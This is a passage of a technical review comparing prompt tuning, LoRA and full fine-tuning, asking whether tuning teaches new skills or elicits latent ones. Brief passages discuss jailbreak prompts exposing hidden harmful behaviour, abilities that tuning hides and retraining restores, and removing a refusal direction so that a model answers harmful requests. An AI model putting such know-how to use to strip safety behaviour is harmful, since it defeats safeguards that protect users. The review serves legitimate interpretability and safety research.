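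The prompt length required is another obstacle. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, proved that prompting is universal even for a transformer with one layer and one head, but that the number of prompt vectors needed to memorise an arbitrary dataset grows exponentially with d × L, the vector width times the sequence length. If that number doubled with each unit increase in d × L, ten tokens of width four would require 2⁴⁰ vectors, about a trillion. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that the amount a prompt can make a transformer memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and has a ceiling however long the prompt is.

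Wang and Lin, in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization*, are more optimistic. They proved that a transformer of constant size can memorise n input-output pairs of sequence length N with a prompt whose length grows roughly as √(nN). For 10,000 pairs of length 100, that is about 1,000 vectors, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their construction trades prompt length against the number of tokens the model generates, a trade-off the single-layer results don't allow for. They also trained prompts for randomly initialised transformers and found that these could memorise finite datasets. But this upper bound and the lower bounds all concern memorisation, which is a much weaker achievement than solving new cases.

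The objection that the weights are specially built does not apply to *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026). The paper shows that a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function, given a suitable soft prompt, and concludes that pretraining is in this sense optional. The prompts make the network imitate the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a classical statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known values and giving more weight to nearby ones. To reproduce a day's temperature curve, for example, a prompt would in effect store readings from various times, and the network would estimate the temperature at 10.30 mostly from the readings around that time.

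By the information test, this is teaching, because the prompt holds everything specific to the function and the random network contributes only a way to look it up and interpolate. Hsu and Lai also found a trade-off among the prompt's length, the size of the numbers in it and the width of the network. The proof gives no reason to think that a prompt of a few dozen vectors could give a random network a skill like judging film reviews.

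### What ordinary models do

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) comes closest to a direct check on a standard language model. It used prefix-tuning to test what information GPT-2 had encoded. On the pretrained model, prefixes matched or beat the usual method, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. On a GPT-2 with random weights, they did worse than every other method and barely beat always guessing the most common answer. Since the prefixes were trained in both cases, the difference came from pretraining. This doesn't contradict Hsu and Lai, because the prompts their proof requires may be far longer than these prefixes, or ordinary training may be unable to find them. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a review, makes the same point about the single-head proof, which included no optimisation or experiment and doesn't imply that training could find the prefix.

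One exception to the attention limit does concern ordinary models. The formula describes text tokens reading a prefix. In a model such as RoBERTa, the prompt positions also read the text, and the trained vector there sets its own scores. Those positions can therefore attend to the text in a pattern that no pretrained token used. Oymak, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning*, analysed a one-layer model of this kind, in which a trained vector q scores every token and a trained vector w classifies the weighted average:

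f(X) = wᵀ Xᵀ softmax(Xq)

They assumed data in which some tokens carry the label and the rest are noise, as when an image shows a few birds against a large background. Training moves q towards the feature that the relevant tokens share, so the model learns to ignore the rest. They proved that, on such data, this arrangement is more expressive than a single self-attention layer whose weights are all trainable. Wang and colleagues measured their skill neurons at prompt positions like these, so part of the gain from training their prompts could have come from a change in how the model attends to the sentence. Petrov and colleagues similarly don't apply their limits to soft prompts placed after the text, because activations in deeper layers at those positions depend on the text.

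Prompts made of real words have much less capacity than soft prompts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that, for certain sets of questions, no fixed transformer can produce every possible set of answers through prompts of reasonable length. They also proved that if a model can't solve a long task unaided, then with high probability a prompt much shorter than the task won't help. Yet Olmo3-32B needed only half a kilobyte to do well at school arithmetic. Presumably the tasks that short prompts do unlock are improbable exceptions because pretraining prepared the model for them.

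Petrov and colleagues applied their limits on prompting to safety. If prompts can only bring out existing skills, then an adversarial prompt that gets harmful behaviour from an aligned model shows that training hid the behaviour without removing it. The results on long and soft prompts weaken that inference for an attacker who can insert thousands of trained vectors, because those vectors could carry new information. The inference remains strong for a short written prompt, unless the prompt itself contains the harmful information.

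## Low-rank adapters on code and mathematics

LoRA adds to the weights that prompting leaves frozen, and in Petrov and colleagues' small model it learned the counting task that prefixes could not. To find out how much an adapter can learn in a large model, Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the same programming and mathematics data both with LoRA and by updating all the weights, then compared the results.

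### The Llama-2-7B experiment

Biderman and colleagues used two kinds of training in each subject. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of plain text, either Python code from GitHub or web pages with mathematical content. Instruction tuning used 73 million tokens of questions and answers for programming and 103 million for mathematics, and ran for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data). For each amount of data, they trained one model with full fine-tuning and three with LoRA, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The adapters covered every matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers. They searched separately for each method's best learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps.

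The programming benchmark is HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each ask for a short Python function. The score is the share of attempts that pass unit tests. The mathematics benchmark is GSM8K. The table compares the methods after the same amount of training.

| Training | Test | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 16.2% | 19.6% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
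| Mathematical web text, 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions, 4 epochs | HumanEval | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Mathematics questions, 4 epochs | GSM8K | 58.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining, no adapter caught up with full fine-tuning, and the gap generally grew with the amount of data. The best adapter needed 20 billion tokens of code to reach 22.4%, while full fine-tuning reached 21.8% with 4 billion. On mathematical text, the best adapter score was 20.3%, which full fine-tuning had passed by 4 billion tokens. The rank-16 adapter stayed between 15.2% and 16.5% however much mathematical text it was trained on, barely above the base model's 14.5%.

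In instruction tuning, a large enough adapter caught up with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning's best programming score was 49.7%, after eight epochs, and the rank-256 adapter scored 49.8% after four. This tie slightly overstates LoRA's performance, because full fine-tuning still did better on first attempts when the models sampled more varied answers. In mathematics, the best scores were 63.4% for the rank-256 adapter and 64.2% for full fine-tuning, and a rank-64 adapter did nearly as well.

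Biderman and colleagues also tuned the model on Tülu-v2-mix, a general collection of about 326,000 examples that includes conversations, code and mathematics. Even a small adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades out of 10. The base model scored 2.74, the rank-16 adapter 6.00 at its best, and full fine-tuning 5.86. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the 0.14-point gap between the adapter and full fine-tuning is not meaningful. On GSM8K the best rank-256 adapter got 33.5% and full fine-tuning 32.4%, but rank 16 got only 28.0%. LoRA generally took four epochs to reach its best results and full fine-tuning took two.

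So the smallest adapter was enough for conversation but too small for arithmetic. Chen and colleagues found much the same division between style and skill when they retrained only the output layer.

### How complex the full update is

Hu and colleagues built LoRA on the hypothesis that the change a model needs has low rank. Biderman and colleagues tested this by measuring the change that full fine-tuning made during continued pretraining on code. Any matrix Δ is a sum of rank-1 pieces,

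Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each uᵢ and vᵢ is a vector of length one and the singular values σᵢ run from largest to smallest. The first k pieces account for this share of the variance:

share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σᵢ²)

With singular values 6, 2, 1 and 1, one piece accounts for 36/42, or 86%, and two account for 40/42, or 95%, so two are enough to pass 90%.

After only 250 million tokens of code, the weight changes from full fine-tuning needed 10 to 100 times as many singular components to explain 90% of their variance as a typical LoRA adapter has, and the number rose with more training. For one 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix, it was more than 1,500.

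This might explain the gap, but the evidence is indirect. Full fine-tuning usually finds a high-rank change, but a low-rank change might work as well. Biderman and colleagues make this point, and add that reproducing the full fine-tuning change may take a higher rank than doing the task. They analysed only continued pretraining, and the change from instruction tuning may be simpler. High rank is also weak evidence that a change holds much information, since a matrix of random noise has high rank too.

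### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a more optimistic account in *LoRA Without Regret*, a post published in September 2025. They accept that LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning when the dataset is very large, but argue that most post-training uses far less data, and that in those cases LoRA learns as fast and ends up as good.

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two supervised datasets, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, using adapters of rank 1 to 512 and tuning the learning rate each time. They measured log loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is less noisy than scores on generated answers. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had almost the same loss curve. Lower-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then fell behind, and they did so sooner the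 lower the rank.

The early agreement follows from how LoRA scales its update. The adapter is an average of r rank-1 terms, multiplied by α:

(α/r) · AB = α · (1/r) · (a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + … + aᵣbᵣᵀ)

Every term starts from the same kind of random values, so the expected first step is the same for each term and for their average, whatever the rank r is. The curves for different ranks were so close that Thinking Machines suspected a bug was making their program ignore the rank. Rank begins to matter only as training goes on.

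Their rule for when it matters compares the amount of information in the data with the adapter's capacity. They estimate capacity at 2 bits per trained parameter, a figure from earlier work on how much networks can memorise, and information at about 1 bit per token, since language models' loss on such datasets is usually close to that. One bit per token overstates the capacity needed, because that is how much memorising the text word for word would take, and a general skill should take less.

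The same rule, applied to Llama-2-7B, fits most of the earlier results. An adapter on all of that model's attention and feed-forward matrices has about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank, which gives it a capacity of about 80 million bits at rank 16, 320 million at rank 64 and 1.3 billion at rank 256. Twenty billion tokens of code carry roughly 20 billion bits, about sixteen times the capacity of the largest adapter. The mathematics questions carry about 103 million bits, which is too many for rank 16 but well within the capacity of rank 64, where the adapters came close to full fine-tuning. The results on the programming questions match the rule less well. Those questions carry about 73 million bits, so rank 64 had four times the capacity it needed, yet it was still eight points behind rank 256 after four epochs, so something other than capacity must have held it back.

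According to Thinking Machines, another condition is that the adapter must cover the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights. An adapter on the attention matrices alone, with 250 million trained parameters, did worse than one on the feed-forward layers alone with 240 million, and adapting both did no better than adapting the feed-forward layers alone. Biderman and colleagues had also found that most of the gain came from the feed-forward layers. This weakens many older comparisons, which followed Hu and colleagues' recommendation to adapt only the attention matrices.

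LoRA also lost more performance than full fine-tuning at large batch sizes. Raising the rank did not help, so the likely cause is that LoRA's update is a product of two matrices, AB, which is harder to optimise than a single matrix. *LoFT* (Tastan et al., 2026) provides some support for this. It kept the low rank but made each update follow the one that full fine-tuning would make, which substantially narrowed the gap.

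### The learning rate

In a fit across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was 9.8 times that for full fine-tuning. A comparison that uses the same rate for both methods will therefore probably handicap LoRA. Thinking Machines say they have no adequate explanation for the ratio.

The choice of learning rate may have affected the code result for Llama-2-7B. In continued pretraining on code, Biderman and colleagues used the same rate, 0.00001, for LoRA and for full fine-tuning. They report searching thoroughly for each method, so that may have been LoRA's best rate, but the search they plot covers only the two instruction-tuning datasets. For mathematical text they gave LoRA four times the rate of full fine-tuning, and the gap between the methods was larger (9 points, against 4 on code). A poor choice of rate might explain some of the gap on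 code, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Full fine-tuning tolerates a badly chosen learning rate much better than LoRA does. In Biderman and colleagues' search on Llama-2-7B, LoRA reached 90% of its best score only at its best rate, while full fine-tuning also did so at two other rates for programming and three for mathematics. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports the same pattern on a different task, deciding whether a prompt is safe. At rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57% over 15 repeated runs each. Both rates turned out to be four times too high, which lowered full fine-tuning's score by only 0.2 points but LoRA's by 3.4, more than the whole gap between them.

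The same problem affects claims that a new variant beats plain LoRA. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten methods with proper learning-rate searches and concluded that badly chosen rates "give a false sense of LoRA advancements". *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), which covers more than 3,000 experiments, likewise found that plain LoRA can match or beat most variants when its settings are right.

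### Independent tests

Two companies have tried to reproduce the findings of Thinking Machines. One is Baseten, whose business includes fine-tuning models for customers. In *Practical LoRA Research*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2025) of Baseten trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes, using 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Another language model made five pass-or-fail judgements of each note. LoRA with ranks of 8 and above performed about as well as full fine-tuning across this range, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples.

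Adapters reached their capacity limit gradually. With 25,000 examples, each doubling of the rank lowered the final loss by about 0.009. This makes it risky to infer from a small gap that a task needs a particular rank. Kirkby and O'Neill also found that small differences in loss can mean significant differences in the quality of the notes, which may explain why adapters can look equal on loss but not on HumanEval.

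Kirkby and O'Neill also tested LoRA-XS, which freezes A and B at values taken from the main directions of the base model's weight matrix and trains only a small square matrix between them. This helps show where new skills come from, because the updates can only recombine directions that the base weights already emphasise. On a 32-billion-parameter model, LoRA-XS needed rank 1,024 to match ordinary LoRA at rank 64, at which point it had about twice as many trained parameters. So it was limited by the directions available or by how easily it could be trained, rather than by its number of parameters. The LoRA-XS paper reports far better results on smaller models, which Kirkby and O'Neill could not reproduce.

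Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the original Thinking Machines post, contains a narrower reproduction. Over 500 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, a rank-1 adapter on SmolLM3 earned the same average reward as full fine-tuning, with the adapter trained at ten times the learning rate. Thinking Machines had also found that rank-1 adapters could match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, and attributes this to how little information each reward carries. The Hugging Face result does not test the claims about supervised fine-tuning.

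### Forgetting

Training a model on one subject often makes it worse at others. Biderman and colleagues measured this with the average score on three multiple-choice benchmarks, two of common sense and one of school science. After 20 billion tokens of code, the model scored 54.5% with full fine-tuning, 61.7% with LoRA at rank 256 and 63.5% with LoRA at rank 16.

An adapter that learned nothing would also forget nothing, so these figures are informative only when the models compared have gained similar skill. On programming questions, LoRA has an advantage by this measure. A rank-256 adapter that scored 49.8% on HumanEval still scored 63.1% on the general benchmarks, while a fully tuned model that scored 49.7% on HumanEval scored only 44.6% on them. Most of the damage from full fine-tuning was therefore unnecessary for reaching this level of programming skill. Standard ways of restraining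 full fine-tuning, such as penalising large weights, did not prevent the damage.

The adapter's advantage disappears in mathematics. After 20 billion tokens of mathematical text, full fine-tuning and the rank-256 adapter did equally well on the general benchmarks (61.8% and 61.6%), but full fine-tuning scored nine points higher on GSM8K. The text is mostly English sentences, which may have helped the model retain its ability with ordinary language. Full fine-tuning also had a slightly better trade-off on mathematics questions.

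*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) reports a closer link between learning and forgetting. Across LoRA runs, a linear function of the fine-tuning loss strongly predicted the amount of forgetting, and models that fit the new data better forgot more. The paper measured forgetting by how far the tuned model's predictions had moved from the base model's, which counts harmless changes as well as harmful ones. The link may therefore look closer than it would on a benchmark.

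Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, have evidence that the link can be loosened. They observed that adapters tend to concentrate their changes in a few directions. To measure this they turn the singular values into shares, pᵢ = σᵢ / (sum of all σᵢ), and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective rank of a matrix is 10 when it has ten equal singular values and close to 1 when one singular value is much larger than the rest. On the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, an adapter with a nominal rank of 896 had an effective rank of 361. Sawada and Goyal added a term to the training objective that rewards a more even spread of singular values.

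They then trained on a mixture of arithmetic, translation and instructions in Hausa, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A moderate weight on the new term lowered perplexity from 4.77 to 4.53 on the training mixture and from 19.6 to 14.65 on encyclopedia text, their main check on forgetting, so the model learned slightly more and forgot much less. Three existing methods that train very few parameters also forgot little, but they learned less, with perplexity on the mixture between 9.7 and 11.5.

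### PEFT-Arena

The most systematic comparison so far is *PEFT-Arena*, by Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026). They tuned Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on either 50,000 worked mathematics solutions or 23,000 medical examples, then tested the models on the new subject and on general ability, meaning instruction following, factual questions and reasoning. The table gives the mathematics results for Qwen2.5-7B. OFT, or orthogonal fine-tuning, multiplies a weight matrix by a trained rotation instead of adding to it. The version shown has slightly fewer trained parameters than the rank-8 adapter.

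| Training | Method | Competition mathematics | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| Supervised | Full fine-tuning | 50.6% | 34.2% |
| Supervised | LoRA, rank 8 | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| Supervised | LoRA, rank 32 | 45.4% | 38.2% |
| Supervised | OFT | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | Full fine-tuning | 47.6% | 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | LoRA, rank 8 | 46.9% | 48.3% |

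The rank-8 adapter was eight points behind full fine-tuning with supervised training. With reinforcement learning it was less than one point behind, and neither method caused any forgetting. The capacity argument predicts this smaller gap, since worked solutions contain far more information than a reward for each attempt.

The medical results fit this pattern only partly. Reinforcement learning hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B's medical score, which went from 46.4% to 46.2% with full fine-tuning and 47.1% with LoRA, while supervised full fine-tuning raised it to 53.6%. Medical questions depend heavily on facts, which rewarding correct answers doesn't supply. But the same reinforcement learning raised Llama3.2-3B-Instruct's score from 41.4% to 45.9% with full fine-tuning and 45.0% with LoRA.

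On that smaller model, supervised LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Its mathematics score fell below the starting point of 27.8% at every rank tested, from 4 to 32, and its general score fell to between 35.8% and 37.6%, compared with 39.8% after full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore does not forget less on every model. The ranks were well below the 256 that Hugging Face recommends for supervised training, so *PEFT-Arena* shows how small adapters perform but provides little evidence on whether LoRA can match full fine-tuning.

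Huang and colleagues also tried scaling down the finished update. For full fine-tuning and LoRA this means moving part of the way back to the base weights W₀ from the tuned weights W\*:

W(s) = W₀ + s · (W\* − W₀), with s between 0 and 1

Scaling the update by some s below 1 often recovered much of the general ability and kept most of the gain in the new subject. For OFT, reducing the rotation instead, at a setting of 0.4, raised the mathematics score from 46.9% to 48.1% and the general score from 44.4% to 47.5%. Stopping the training early did not give the same benefit. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin et al., 2026) recommends a small learning rate for a similar reason. If a weaker version of an update is better at both the new task and the old ones, some of the forgetting was not necessary for learning the new task.

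### New information and the gap

Across these experiments, small adapters fall behind full fine-tuning when the training data contain a lot of information, as with billions of tokens of text or long worked solutions, but keep up when the data contain little, as with short instruction sets or rewards. Even so, the scores on code don't support the conclusion that full fine-tuning teaches new skills while LoRA only elicits latent ones. Between 250 million and 20 billion tokens of Python, the rank-256 adapter's HumanEval score rose from 14.4% to 22.4%, while full fine-tuning's rose from 15.2% to 26.3%. The adapter's gain was about 70% as large. If the fully tuned model learned something new from the code, the adapter very probably learned some of it too.

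Matching the performance of full fine-tuning doesn't prove that an adapter only elicited latent skills, either. At rank 256, the adapter has 640 million trained parameters, nearly a tenth of the model's size. It can hold about seventeen times the information in the programming questions, so it could in principle have stored all of them. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods can leave the weights with quite different structures even when they score the same.

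The contrast between training on plain code and training on programming questions is better evidence of latent skill. Full fine-tuning scored 49.7% after eight epochs of programming questions and 26.3% after plain code, although the questions came to about 580 million tokens, a thirty-fourth as many as the plain code. Biderman and colleagues attribute this to the questions' resemblance to the test. If they are right, part of the gain came from practice in turning a description into a function, a task for which the model already had many of the component skills. But GPT-4 wrote much of the question material, which may therefore also have contained techniques that Llama-2-7B lacked.

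The rank an adapter needs to match full fine-tuning may not reliably measure how much of a skill is new. Biderman and colleagues suggest that rank 64 was enough for mathematics questions but not for programming ones because mathematics problems in English are closer to the pretraining text than code is. In continued pretraining, however, the largest adapter fell further behind full fine-tuning on mathematics than on code.

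## What changes inside a model when it is tuned

Test scores alone can't show whether tuning taught a model a new skill, so several groups have compared the insides of models before and after tuning. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues worked mainly with small models whose abilities they had chosen.

### Small models with known abilities

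Jain and colleagues produced some of their models with Tracr, a library that translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. They pretrained others on strings of letters from a formal grammar. Each string began with markers for the task, such as counting, and the letter to count. In the main experiment, the pretrained models could count the letter a and had received varying amounts of training on counting b. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights to count b.

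In some or all of the strings in the tuning data, b occurred exactly once more than a, so a model that could already count a could find the answer by counting a and adding one. This method correctly gives 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with four a's and two b's, which is wrong.

Whether the model relied on the shortcut depended on pretraining. If only one in a thousand counting examples in pretraining had asked for b, the tuned model did well only on test strings where the shortcut held. It learned to count b properly only when the shortcut failed on some tuning strings and the learning rate was the higher of the two that Jain and colleagues tried. If b had been common in pretraining, the model learned to count it even when the shortcut held for most of the tuning strings.

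Jain and colleagues suspected that the models relying on the shortcut still counted a's as before, with a thin addition on top, which they call a wrapper. Pruning supported this. After tuning at the lower learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the model better at counting a's and worse at the new task. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations of one layer, could still recover the number of a's much as in the untuned model, except when b had been rare in pretraining and tuning used the higher learning rate.

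When the tuned models were trained to count *a* again, those that had often seen *b* in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely seen it took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining, but not *a*, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. Where *b* had been rare, recovery after a wrapper therefore took only a third fewer steps than learning to count *a* for the first time.

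The old ability also survived in small models that write simple stories. Jain and colleagues pretrained these models to include requested features such as plot twists, tuned them to stop writing twists, then retrained them on twists. One tuned model wrote twists in 12% of its stories before retraining and 56% after 30 steps. A comparison model that had never seen twists in pretraining went from 12% to 31% over the same 30 steps, though it caught up by 3,000. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and the gap after 30 steps may be nine stories against five. The probes are better evidence that the ability survived, because they could still detect twists inside the tuned models.

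These experiments show that tuning can hide an ability while leaving it almost intact. They are weaker evidence that tuning adds little in general, because the data let a model solve the task with a simple wrapper that added one to an old count. The models that learned to count b without this shortcut had to learn more than a wrapper.

Jain and colleagues changed every weight and used no adapters. Removing an adapter restores the model's old abilities exactly, but those abilities may also come back by accident. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that merging separately trained adapters into one model can bring back latent reasoning text. It traces the conflict between the adapters to the last 6 to 10 layers, and suppressing the directions involved greatly reduced how much of this text reappeared.

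### A circuit that tuning strengthens

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a skill that the base model LLaMA-7B already had in part. Each test problem lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The base model named the right object 66% of the time, against 14% by chance. Two copies tuned on arithmetic, an unrelated task, reached 82%, one with LoRA and the other with full fine-tuning.

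To find the attention heads responsible, Prakash and colleagues ran the base model on a problem and replaced its activations, one connection at a time, with those from a run on a scrambled problem. A connection matters if this lowers the probability of the right answer. Removing heads that contributed almost nothing left a circuit of 72 heads. With every other head fixed at its average output, the base model still scored 66%.

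The circuit finds an object by its position in the list. Some heads gather information around the box's label and compute the position of its object. Others pass that position to the end of the text, where a last group uses it to look up the object. When Prakash and colleagues copied in activations from a problem whose answer was at a different position, the model tended to name the object at that position in the original list.

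They then tested the same 72 heads, without adjustment, in the tuned models.

| Model | Tuning | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, original 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero, so the original heads account for most of the skill in every model. Further tests showed that each group of heads kept the same function. Prakash and colleagues conclude that tuning improved an existing mechanism rather than replacing it.

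The table also shows that the original heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that arithmetic training added. When Prakash and colleagues repeated their search on the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads, which contained roughly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Copying the outputs of a tuned model's object-lookup heads into LLaMA-7B raised its score to the tuned model's. So tuning recruited about a hundred more heads to carry out a method learned in pretraining, which is more than eliciting a finished skill but less than teaching a new way to solve the problem.

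Prakash and colleagues studied only one task, and they chose one that the base model could already do two times out of three. This evidence is too narrow to support their suggestion that fine-tuning is much less likely to introduce dangerous behaviour if developers train base models responsibly. A skill might develop quite differently if the base model has no circuit for fine-tuning to strengthen.

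### New directions in the weights

LoRA and full fine-tuning had much the same effect on the box problems, but they can leave different marks on the weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues split each weight matrix, before and after tuning, into the same kind of rank-1 pieces σuvᵀ that Biderman and colleagues used for the change from fine-tuning. Here u is the direction of a piece's output and σ is its strength. They took the ten strongest pieces of the tuned matrix and compared the direction of each, yⱼ, with every direction xᵢ in the base matrix. They call yⱼ an intruder dimension if

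maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and ε is a threshold that the researchers varied. So an intruder is a strong direction that resembles none of the original ones.

"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" examined RoBERTa-base tuned on six classification tasks, LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions, and the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. It looked for intruders, which are strong directions in the tuned weights that are unlike any in the original weights. LoRA produced them at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa and up to at least 256 in Llama-2-7B. Full fine-tuning almost never did, because it made only small changes to the existing strong directions. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none, which suggests that intruders result from restricting the update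 to a few directions.

An intruder is not necessarily the place where LoRA stored a new skill, because a direction made entirely of old ones can meet the definition. A square matrix of width 4,096 has 4,096 u vectors, which together span the whole space, so every possible direction is a mixture of them. A mixture of all 4,096 in equal parts has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each one, so it would count as an intruder at any threshold in the study.

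A better test is whether the skill depends on the intruder. Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) · σuvᵀ

The factor λ scales the intruder's strength, with 1 leaving it unchanged and 0 removing it. In a rank-256 adapter trained on mathematics questions, λ = 0.3 reversed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model trained to match questions, λ = 0.7 also reversed a third, with no loss of accuracy. Shrinking a neighbouring component of similar strength that came from pretraining made forgetting worse. The intruders therefore seem to harm old abilities more than they help the new one.

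The new skill may still depend partly on the intruder dimensions. At λ = 0.3 an intruder keeps 30% of its strength, and a classifier may need only a weak signal in the right direction. Shuttleworth and colleagues claim only that the intruders' strength isn't essential to the new task.

Models with more intruders also tended to forget more. In RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97, while the number of intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. At high learning rates, LoRA models forgot more than the fully tuned one. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Each task added intruders, and performance on earlier tasks declined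 faster than with full fine-tuning.

### Old features in new contexts

A direction in a weight matrix has no obvious meaning, so other studies look at activations through a sparse autoencoder. This is a small separate network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each of the model's internal vectors x from a few of them:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

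Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constant vectors b_enc and b_dec to make x̂ as close to x as possible. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is how strongly that feature is active. Because only a few features can be active at once, many specialise in a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. If A is the direction of the Python feature and B is the direction of a feature for questions, a question about Python might be represented as 3A + B.

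Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained sparse dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 65,536 features each and 100 active at a time, then applied them to the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. If tuning had added many new features, these dictionaries should have reconstructed the tuned models' activations poorly. Moving from ordinary web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the tuned model added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text rather than the change of model.

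An obvious explanation is that the two models' activations are nearly the same. Galichin and colleagues therefore kept only the tokens on which the two models' vectors had a cosine below 0.9, which was 13% to 17% of them at typical depths. On these tokens they measured how many features the two models shared:

IR = (features active in both) / (features active in either)

If each model activates 100 features and they share 40, IR is 40/160, or 0.25. Measured values ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift.

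Their other measure allows for more new features than this conclusion suggests. It divides the dictionary's error on the tuned model's activations by the distance between the two models' activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. A ratio below 1 shows that the dictionary captures something particular to the tuned model, but its error is still 30% to 70% as large as the difference between the models. Some of that is the dictionary's ordinary error, which also occurs on the base model, and some could be new structure.

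Galichin and colleagues used refusal, the habit of declining harmful requests, as a case study. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls refusal. The team computed this direction for Gemma-2-2B by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then tried to rebuild it from the 64 dictionary features whose activity rose most on harmful requests, choosing the features once from the chat model and once from the base model.

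| | 64 features chosen from the chat model | 64 features chosen from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of safe answers to harmful requests after removing the rebuilt direction | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Share of harmless requests refused after adding the rebuilt direction | about 0.5 | below 0.05 |

Only five features appeared in both sets. Apparently, the base model's dictionary already contained the concepts needed to control refusal, and tuning connected them to harmful requests. However, the rebuilt direction has a cosine of only 0.51 with the true direction, which leaves about three quarters of the true direction's squared length unaccounted for. The comparison is also imperfect because the chat model received each request in its usual chat format, while the base model received it as plain text followed by a line break.

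A model could assemble a new procedure entirely from old features, so feature drift is also not the same as elicitation. The same doubt applies to the skill neurons in RoBERTa.

### Evidence for new directions

Wang, He and Ling (2026) reached a different conclusion about LoRA in *From Behavior to Geometry*. They tuned a language model to decide which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses, and asked whether LoRA creates new directions that separate the senses or reshapes existing ones. They found that it creates new ones, concentrated in the middle layers and at the text positions that matter for the task. They think this explains why LoRA models do well on the kind of text they trained on but transfer poorly to other kinds. When they put more of the adapter's capacity into those layers and made some smaller adjustments, the model improved on both familiar and unfamiliar text without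 a larger training budget.

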